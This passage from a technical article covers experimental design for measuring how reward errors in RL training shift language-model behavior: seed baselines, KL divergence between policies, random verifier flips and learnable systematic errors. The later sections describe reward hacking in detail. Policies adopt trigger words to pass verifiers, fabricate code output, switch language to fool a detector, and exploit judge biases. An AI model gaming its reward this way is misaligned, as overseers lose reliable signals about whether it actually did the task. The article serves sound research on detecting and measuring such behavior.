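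A retrained reward model's scores may also be more spread out than the original's, which alone moves the policy further under a fixed β. If the training pipeline normalizes rewards, the experimenter should normalize both reward models before computing δ. Otherwise, the change of scale is part of the perturbation.

### What to record

The KL divergence between the two trained policies captures any difference between their response probabilities, including differences nobody thought to look for. The KL divergence in the training objective compares one policy with the reference policy, so two policies can score the same on it and still be far from each other.

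The divergence between two policies depends on which policy's responses it is averaged over. Suppose a behavior appears in 0.01 percent of policy A's responses and 10 percent of policy B's, and the policies are otherwise alike. The divergence of A from B, averaged over A's responses, is only 0.10 nats, because A almost never produces the behavior. The divergence of B from A, averaged over B's responses, is 0.60 nats. Computing both avoids missing a behavior that only one policy has.

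Experimenters estimate the divergence from samples, most simply by averaging the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Their alternative is to compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and add up the results. They prove that this estimate's variance is never higher than the simpler one's, and it needs no extra computation because the models already produce those distributions.

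A KL divergence doesn't show what changed or whether the change is bad. A win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response, comes closer to measuring quality. But as with a gold reward, if the judge shares a bias with the reward model, the effects of that bias will look like improvements. A win rate of 50 percent can mean that the policies are the same or that improvements on some prompts offset losses on others.

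Task accuracy has the same problem. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compared individual answers before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Fine-tuning corrected 25 answers and broke 25 others on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and corrected 51 and broke 51 on GPQA, a set of science questions. Accuracy was unchanged in both cases, so the experimenter should count changes in each direction. Some answers will also change between two runs with the same reward, so the experimenter should count those as a baseline.

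Rates of named behaviors, such as refusal, flattery or answers over a certain length, are the easiest results to interpret, but they cover only what the experimenter lists. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The list should include skills and behaviors that the altered reward isn't expected to affect. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* reports a run trained against a judge of helpfulness, in which strict accuracy at following instructions rose by about five points in one Indian language, while the F1 score for extracting answers from a passage, which combines precision and completeness, fell by two thirds. The size of the effect is uncertain because it comes from a single run, but an evaluation of instruction-following alone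 would have shown only the gain.

### How an average hides a concentrated change

If 5 percent of a policy's responses to each of 1,000 prompts are flattering, and a reward error raises this to 65 percent on 20 of the prompts, the average rises only to 6.2 percent. OpenAI saw a similar concentration in ChatGPT use, where the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

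Comparing the policies on each prompt reveals such changes but also produces false alarms. With 20 responses per prompt from each policy and a true rate of 50 percent for both, about 17 of 1,000 prompts will show a gap of 40 points or more by chance. One solution is to use half the responses to pick out the most affected prompts and the other half to measure the effect. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* when they studied which prompts most often get past a model's safety training.

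### Why the baseline comes first

Two runs with the same reward and settings but different random seeds produce different policies. The seed typically controls the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples during training. It may also control which prompts the run uses and the starting values of any newly added weights. The difference between such runs is the baseline variation, and the effect of a reward perturbation must be distinguished from it.

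Baseline variation can range from under a point to more than every effect under study. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to locate items on a screen, scores varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points across three GRPO runs, depending on the benchmark. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason in Greek, and three seeds gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range exceeded every difference they had measured between single runs with different data or training recipes. Three runs are also too few to estimate this variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

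Each recorded behavior needs its own baseline, because some behaviors vary much more than others within the same runs. In the Greek experiment, the share of responses without a final answer in the requested form was 10, 41 and 3 percent across runs, but the models reasoned in Greek every time, and median reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared two training methods on competition mathematics at three seeds. The difference in single-attempt accuracy changed sign across seeds (−0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points), but the same method solved a larger share of problems at least once in 256 attempts at every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points.

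The baseline also depends on the training pipeline. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), running DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, before GRPO roughly halved the variation between seeds in one measure on two models. A baseline taken from another project may therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Evaluation adds its own randomness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine unchanged models 20 times each, and accuracy on a test of 30 questions varied by up to 15 percent. Using more questions and more responses per question reduces this noise, but not the differences between training runs.

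The KL divergence between policies trained on different rewards is meaningful only when compared with the divergence between policies trained on the same reward. Differences in a behavior's rate between same-reward runs can be positive or negative, so they average out over many runs. But a true KL divergence is never negative, so its average over same-reward pairs stays above zero no matter how many pairs are included.

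Using the same seeds for both rewards may reduce noise in the measured shift. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained models with two algorithms on the same three seeds. For the smaller model, the standard deviations across seeds were 0.46 and 0.60 points, so if the runs were unrelated, the differences between the algorithms would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The actual differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Three pairs are too few to establish that pairing caused the smaller spread, but pairing requires no extra runs.

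A run with random rewards is a useful extra control. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studied models that improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. In that paper, two checkpoints of one model learned different things when trained on identical responses and random rewards. Without this control, an experimenter may credit the reward with changes that any reward would have produced.

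### Two experiments with repeated seeds

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) tested whether a reward could make a model's decisions depend more on its written reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. One reward was 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The other was the same, except that a correct decision received 1.3 if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed it. They trained with GRPO for 150 iterations, using three seeds for each reward.

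To measure dependence on the reasoning, the study replaced it with neutral filler and took the share of decisions that changed, then subtracted the share that changed when the first half of the reasoning was kept. The difference was 12.6 percentage points before reinforcement learning, and the table shows the difference afterwards.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
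| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| With the dependence bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

The means differ by 5.6 points, while the runs under the first reward span 18 points. The standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. Comparing only one run per reward could have given a difference anywhere from −4.7 to +18 points.

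A significance test across test items would not have revealed the problem, because all six results were statistically significant, including the −7.0 and the +11.0 from the same reward. The test shows that a particular trained model has a property, not that the reward produced it. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should count each training run as one observation when comparing rewards.

Chang and colleagues started from 75 base models with one billion parameters, made from 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds each. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They drew 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. After correction for sampling noise, the prompt-by-prompt rates of two models from the same base correlated at 0.984.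 The correlation was 0.811 with a different pretraining seed and 0.779 with different pretraining data.

Models from the same base were highly correlated but could still differ in their overall rates, since a correlation ignores a shift that affects all prompts alike. The safety-training seed accounted for 19 percent of the variance in the average rate, the base model for 32 percent and the pretraining data for 49 percent. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4 percent of cases. An estimate of a dataset's average rate from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between datasets. Using three base models reduced the error to 1.99 points.

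Starting every run of a reward experiment from the same checkpoint removes the variation between base models, but the result may then hold only for that checkpoint. The 0.984 may also be too optimistic for reinforcement learning, because the safety training used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and its seed changed only the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy also generates its own training data, so an early random difference can affect what it learns next.

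Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. Models built on the three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset and 0.985 for a shared base model. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations were enough to make the runs diverge.

### An example with eight runs

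The following numbers are invented. An experimenter trains four policies on reward A and four on reward B, and measures how often each policy flatters the user.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 12% | 11% | 13% | 11.5% |
| B | 15% | 12% | 17% | 16% | 15.0% |

The difference is 3.5 points. The standard deviations are 1.3 points under A and 2.2 under B, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.3²/4 + 2.2²/4), or about 1.3. With so few runs, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 6.8 points. Reward B probably causes more flattery, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

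With only one run per reward, the experimenter would have seen one of 16 possible pairs, whose differences range from −1 to 7 points. Six pairs show an increase of at least 5 points, one shows no difference and one shows a decrease. The experimenter could not tell from a single pair where its difference falls in this range.

Part of the variation may come from evaluation. If each percentage is based on 1,000 responses, sampling alone gives it a standard error of about 1 point. With 10,000 responses, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, and most of the remaining variation is between runs.

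Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs needed. To detect a difference Δ at the 5 percent level with 90 percent probability, each condition needs about 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, each condition needs 11 runs to detect a difference of 6.3 points and 40 to detect 3.2 points, which was more than they could run. In the invented example, σ is about 1.8, so detecting a true difference of 3.5 points takes six runs per reward, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 67.

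A study with one run per condition can show that two trained models differ, but it can attribute the difference to the reward only if it is far larger than the baseline variation in that behavior in the same pipeline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, accepts a single run for measurements such as training speed, where repeated measurements within the run bound the error, but not as evidence of a two-point gain in accuracy.

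Xu's retraining experiment, the most direct test in *The Policy Cliff*, has this weakness. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model with three reward models, then trained it again after slightly modifying the safety reward model. Scores on several safety and values benchmarks changed considerably. They also changed considerably when Xu kept the original rewards and removed about 200 ambiguous prompts. Xu interprets both results as evidence of sensitivity, but large baseline variation would produce the same pattern. Xu says that two software frameworks gave similar final performance, which suggests that the variation may have been modest, but reports no repeated runs that would measure it. Xu also doesn't report the size of the change to the safety reward, so we can't calculate how much behavior changed per unit of reward error.

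Baseline runs take a lot of compute, but one set can serve every perturbation tested on the same pipeline. If there is only enough compute for a few more runs, the experimenter can spread them over several sizes of one perturbation and fit a line through all the results, including the baseline runs at size zero. The slope estimates policy sensitivity without depending on any single run. The method assumes that behavior changes roughly in proportion to the error, which isn't true near a tie.

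## Retraining with random errors in the reward

The most direct way to measure the effect of reward errors is to add some and retrain. On a task with a reliable verifier, such as programming problems with unit tests, the experimenter flips a known share of the verdicts at random during training, then grades the trained policy with the clean verifier. Random errors are the mildest kind, because a policy cannot learn to trigger them.

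### How random errors shrink the training signal

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it passes, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response therefore earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong response earns an average equal to the false-positive rate. The gap between the two averages is

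J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Youden's index, J, is the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and it equals 1 for a perfect verifier. Any amount the errors add equally to every response's reward cancels when the advantages are computed. Averaged over the random flips, each advantage is therefore J times its value without errors.

Suppose a quarter of a group's responses are correct, the false-positive rate is 10 percent and the false-negative rate is 20 percent, so J is 0.7. The average reward is 0.8 for correct responses, 0.1 for wrong ones and 0.275 for the whole group. A correct response's advantage then averages 0.525, compared with 0.75 without reward errors, and a wrong response's averages −0.175, compared with −0.25. Both shrink by 30 percent but keep their signs. A flipped reward can still reverse the sign in a particular group, but these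 reversals average out over many groups.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. They model GRPO on one prompt with two kinds of response, correct and wrong. If w is the probability of a wrong response, s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards and η is the step size, then

rate of change of w = −η × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, wrong responses die out, and the model predicts that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. When J is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, wrong responses take over.

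Late in training, the same model predicts a larger slowdown. With no false negatives, the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes ten times as many steps in total instead of about three times as many. A developer with a fixed compute budget would end up with lower final accuracy.

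### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8 percent of the test problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
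| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, and the gains were roughly proportional to J. Training without reward errors gained 8.0 points, and multiplying that by J gives 5.6 points at J = 0.7 and 2.4 at J = 0.3. The actual gain at J = 0.7 was 5.8 points, and the two gains at J = 0.3 were 3.2 and 1.8. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

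The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the model predicts. The misleading signal was about a tenth as strong as the clean one, yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points. Rad and colleagues suspect that a worsening policy writes more responses that exceed the length limit. The training software gives those responses zero reward, which adds false negatives and pushes J down further. The run may therefore contain errors besides the flips that the experimenter adds.

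At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The difference is modest, at 1.4 points or about eight test problems, but the equation suggests a cause. Early in training, the verifier with only false negatives passes about 4 percent of responses, so s is 0.19. The one with only false positives passes 74 percent, so s is 0.44. Dividing by s makes the average signal 2.3 times as strong for the verifier with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the late-training rates, but by those rates the verifier without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse.

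The verifier's overall accuracy would have been a misleading guide to J. On the untrained model's responses, the verifier with only false negatives is right 91 percent of the time, while the one with the same J but only false positives is right 39 percent of the time.

### Errors shared by all responses to a prompt

Random errors can be correlated. For example, a faulty unit test can misjudge every response to a problem in the same way. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four noise structures on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems with 16 responses per problem and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of tests passed. A response without a code block instead received −0.25, which the noise never changed.

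Each row below lists what a single random decision can flip, and each decision has a 10 percent chance of causing a flip. The scores come from the clean unit tests.

| What each decision flips | Runs | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean reward) | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all responses to a problem | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test for all responses to a problem | 2 | 0.893 | 0.881 |
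| All tests for one response | 2 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test for one response | 2 | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by less than a point. Errors on single responses lowered the best score by 3.6 to 4.6 points and the final score by 2.1 to 3.2. Each setting had only two runs, but a second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with errors on single responses.

Flipping all the verdicts in a fraction p of groups does so little harm because the average advantage keeps its sign whenever p is below one half. Both error rates equal p, so J is 1 − 2p. A flip turns each reward r into 1 − r. The group's mean changes in the same way and its standard deviation stays the same, so every normalized advantage A becomes −A. The average is therefore (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A.

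Plesner and colleagues note two limits to this argument. The format penalty does not flip with the other rewards, so the advantages do not simply reverse in groups that contain it. Clipping, the usual cap on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, also affects positive and negative advantages differently.

Flipping the rewards of single responses has the same effect on average rewards as flipping whole groups, but the normalized advantage doesn't scale the same way because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each noisy group. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is correct. Its clean normalized advantage is 3.87. If 10 percent of whole groups flip, the average falls to 3.10, which is 80 percent of the clean value. If each response instead has an independent 10 percent chance of flipping, the average falls to about 2.28, or 59 percent, because one or two wrong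 responses are usually marked correct too.

Groups in which all responses are equally good add a second problem. They normally have no effect on training, and flipping all the rewards in a group together doesn't change this because the rewards stay equal. Flipping each reward independently with 10 percent probability makes the rewards unequal in 81 percent of such groups. If just one reward flips, its response gets an advantage of either 3.87 or -3.87. These effects cancel on average but make training noisier, and such groups become more common as the policy gets better at the training problems.

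*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for independent flips in large groups. Normalization multiplies J by the ratio of the clean rewards' standard deviation to the noisy rewards'. That ratio is small on prompts the policy almost always fails, so random errors weaken the signal most where correct responses are rare.

Plesner and colleagues then varied the share of whole-group flips across 37 runs, with three to six seeds per setting. To avoid picking checkpoints that scored well by chance, they averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. The clean average was 0.890.

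| Share of groups flipped | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stayed within one point at every tested error rate up to 20 percent, but the interval at 20 percent includes a loss of almost three points, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a tolerance threshold. The intervals also reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, not the uncertainty from having so few problems. At 50 percent, the four runs differed so much that the interval extends beyond any possible score.

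This tolerance depends partly on repetition, because the experiment drew new flips each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step and 260 steps, each problem came up about 33 times. The chance that most of those 33 groups flip is under 1 percent at a 30 percent flip rate and 12 percent at a 40 percent rate. This calculation ignores what the policy learns about one problem from the others, but it fits the sharp drop between 30 and 40 percent. Errors can also average out across problems, as they must have in the runs by Rad and colleagues, where each problem came up only twice.

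Plesner and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of false positives and false negatives, but could not because their design applied errors to whole groups of responses. If every wrong response in a group passes, or every correct one fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

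A smaller check on GPQA used a related algorithm and one run per setting. The best score rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30 percent whole-group flips. Clean rewards added only six points, so there was little gain for noise to reduce.

### Models and settings that tolerate less

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics using PPO with no KL penalty, and flipped all the rewards for a randomly chosen share of questions. With rewards flipped for 40 percent of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. With 50 percent flipped, training failed.

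Most of that climb did not require an accurate verifier. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignored the answer, the same model peaked at 70.2 percent before its responses grew too long and its score declined. Accurate verification raised the peak by less than six points over the phrase reward, and 40 percent flips removed almost four of those points. That loss is most of the advantage over the phrase reward, but a small part of the climb from the starting score of 5 percent.

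Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that it collapsed when 30 percent of rewards were flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the poor tolerance to the model's weak mathematical reasoning, which also limited it with clean rewards. In single runs by Plesner and colleagues, the same model's best MBPP score under whole-group flips was between 0.643 and 0.678, close to the clean 0.658. Its scores later fell well below their peaks both with and without noise. Low tolerance therefore seems to depend on the task and training method as well as the model.

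El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses with independent flips on single responses. The table shows their results with a false-positive rate of 30 percent and a false-negative rate of 40 percent, so J is 0.3 in every row. GSM8K, like MATH, is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Clean reward | Noisy reward | Noisy reward with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
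| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The loss ranges from 0.2 to 27.4 points at the same J. The largest loss in the paper, 30.7 points, was for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. Some of the spread may be baseline variation. For instance, Llama-3.2-3B lost more at J = 0.7 (1.8 points) than at J = 0.3. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose central results come from a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

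The training settings also differed from those in the more optimistic studies. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, and with this penalty random errors lower final accuracy as well as slow training. Random flips multiply the average reward gap by J, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising β to β/J. If a policy starts at 30 percent accuracy and β = 0.2, the optimal policy reaches 98 percent with clean rewards but only 66 percent at J = 0.3, and more training cannot close that gap. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a KL penalty to their model.

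El Mansouri and colleagues also trained without clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so part of the accuracy loss may come from the lack of clipping.

The last column of the table helps separate the possible causes. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides by J, which restores the average signal to full strength but magnifies the random variation around it. For Qwen3-4B, it recovered only 6.7 of the 27.4 points lost, so the weaker average signal probably explains less than half of the loss. The extra variation may explain much of the rest.

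### What random flips leave out

In these experiments, the policy's sensitivity to reward errors varies with the error rate. In the MBPP runs, flipping the first 20 percent of groups lowered the score by 0.6 points, while going from 30 to 40 percent lowered it by another 6.4. A straight line fitted to all the results would overstate the effect of rare errors and understate the effect of common ones. A sensitivity estimate is useful only when reported with the range of error rates, the noise structure and the training settings used to obtain it.

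These studies also measure only success at the task, which is a small part of a policy's behavior. Even two measures of success can respond differently to the same errors. With 40 percent whole-group flips, the best single-attempt success rate on MBPP fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4 percent. Part of the training gain may also come from the model learning to finish with a code block, which the uncorrupted format penalty still encouraged.

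Reward errors can also hurt performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics training in which uncorrected verifier noise was associated with a drop from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-C, a science test. Some of that noise was related to answer format.

Newly drawn flips cannot simulate a verifier that misjudges the same problem in the same way every time. With such a verifier, seeing the problem 33 times repeats the mistake instead of averaging it out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with fixed wrong answer keys, taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Testing errors tied to a property of the response, which a policy can learn to produce, requires a different experiment.

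Plesner and colleagues came closer to realistic errors by replacing the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. This is consistent with reward hacking. But the judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, and each trained only one policy, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

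## Retraining with systematic errors the model can learn

A systematic error depends on some property of the response, so training can make the error more common by making that property more common. A random error keeps the same rate however the policy changes, so two errors with equal rates before training can have very different effects.

Suppose a policy answers 20 percent of questions correctly and the verifier passes 10 percent of its wrong answers. If the verifier passes them at random, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.1 on average, and with a very weak KL penalty the optimal policy is almost always right. Suppose instead that the verifier passes every wrong answer containing a certain word, and 10 percent of wrong answers contain it. These answers make up 8 percent of all responses and get the same reward as correct ones. At the optimum, correct answers and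 wrong answers with the word stay in their original ratio of 20 to 8, so 8/28 of the output, or 29 percent, is wrong. Every remaining wrong answer contains the word, so the verifier's false-positive rate has risen from 10 to 100 percent.

Real training can do worse than this optimum, which assumes that the policy can already separate correct answers from failed attempts, the skill training is supposed to teach. Early on, a response that includes the trigger word always earns 1, while an attempt to solve the problem without it earns 0.2 on average, and writing a word is much easier to learn than solving the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks the hacked share, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In the example it is 29 percent both before training and at the optimum, so a rise during training would mean that the policy is learning the trigger faster than the task.

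### Rewarding a single word

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of decimal numbers, for which an exact verifier is available. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps using a variant of GRPO, with new questions at every step. Some altered verifiers passed wrong answers at random. Others passed any response containing a trigger word, or any answer close enough to the correct value. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model solved in one attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

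| Verifier used in training | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 16 attempts | OLMo, 1 attempt | OLMo, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Passes responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
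| Passes responses containing "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began their responses with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Once every response passed, the rewards within each group were equal and learning stopped. Qwen could still solve almost as many problems in 16 attempts as after exact training. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote something resembling code and then made up its output, since nothing ran the code. Qwen's score over 16 attempts fell far below its score before training, so it had lost an ability it started with.

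The "Certainly" plateau and the "python" collapse recurred across three seeds, although the scores varied, and the same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. This makes the contrast with random errors much more reliable than most single-run results. However, the evidence comes from one narrow task, which Egashira and colleagues had tuned so that exact training would raise accuracy from about 20 to 90 percent.

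Wrongly rejecting correct answers usually did less damage than rewarding wrong ones, because a policy can still earn the reward if it has another way to write a correct answer. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical formatting mark, Qwen still reached 85.2 percent. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Accuracy rose late in training in both cases.

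### Predicting the damage from a trigger

The starting error rate does not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier to accept nearly correct answers only above the correct value, or only below it, which halved the accepted range. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided error probably pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

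For trigger phrases, they examined how often the phrase appears in the untrained model's responses and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of responses containing the phrase when the exact verifier scores them. Suppose all questions are equally hard and the policy gets 20 percent right, so that rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. If responses with the phrase are right 30 percent of the time, its conditional advantage in large groups is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.4, or +0.25. At 15 percent, it is −0.125.

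They then trained about 60 models, each rewarded for a different three-word phrase. The table shows four examples they chose to illustrate the pattern. The last column is the final average reward under the exact verifier.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
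| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency, but the examples do not support multiplying them. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" differ by only a factor of two, yet one model nearly matched exact training and the other scored almost zero. The products for the two positive phrases differ by a factor of three, yet those models ended up close together.

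Egashira and colleagues instead plot the two properties separately. If the conditional advantage is positive, the phrase tends to accompany good reasoning, so the policy picks it up along with correct answers and then plateaus. If it is negative, the outcome depends on whether the policy adopts the phrase before honest reasoning improves. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared, whereas "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

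The predictor is therefore useful for sorting triggers, but not for calculating the size of the damage. Every phrase in the experiment appeared in 5 to 15 percent of initial responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare triggers. Each phrase also had only one run, and another seed might have changed the outcome for a phrase near the boundary.

The effect also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards the trigger. When the verifier passed "python" responses only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the verifier passed them half the time, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was close to normal.

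Gupta and Joshi attribute the result for the trigger rewarded half the time to a conditional advantage that is too low. But the exact verifier determines that advantage, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded. The difference in reward between correct and wrong answers explains the result better. If every response contained "python" and the trigger were always rewarded, correct and wrong answers would receive the same reward. If the trigger were instead rewarded 80 percent of the time, wrong answers would receive 0.8 on average and correct answers 1. The error would then act like a random false-positive rate of 80 percent, with J equal to 0.2, and the policy could still learn slowly. When the trigger is rewarded half the time, honest attempts also have a higher expected reward once their accuracy passes 50 percent.

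### Whether the policy finds the error

Whether an error matters can depend on the starting policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as well as with an exact verifier. But it did worse than the base models with "Certainly", and it collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted nearly correct answers.

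*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar contrast with a judge built to accept any answer outside the requested box. A policy seeded with such responses began exploiting the judge at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. A policy without this seeding produced five such responses in 76,800 samples and never exploited the error. The study counts exploitation only when the share of wrong but accepted responses is at least five points above its starting value at two consecutive evaluations. Experimenters can use the same rule to separate a judge's initial mistakes from what the policy learns.

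Chance also affects whether a model discovers an error it can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged mathematics answers as either right or wrong. Five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A single run could have made the error look harmless or catastrophic.

When a reward error is easy to find, the number of training steps before the policy exploits it is informative. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added one bias at a time to a judge's reward, favoring particular wording, formatting, tone or self-praise, on two datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight bias-dataset combinations after 68 to 478 steps, so a comparison that stopped at 60 steps would have missed all six. The policies never exploited the other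 two combinations, and they took longer to exploit biases less closely tied to the task.

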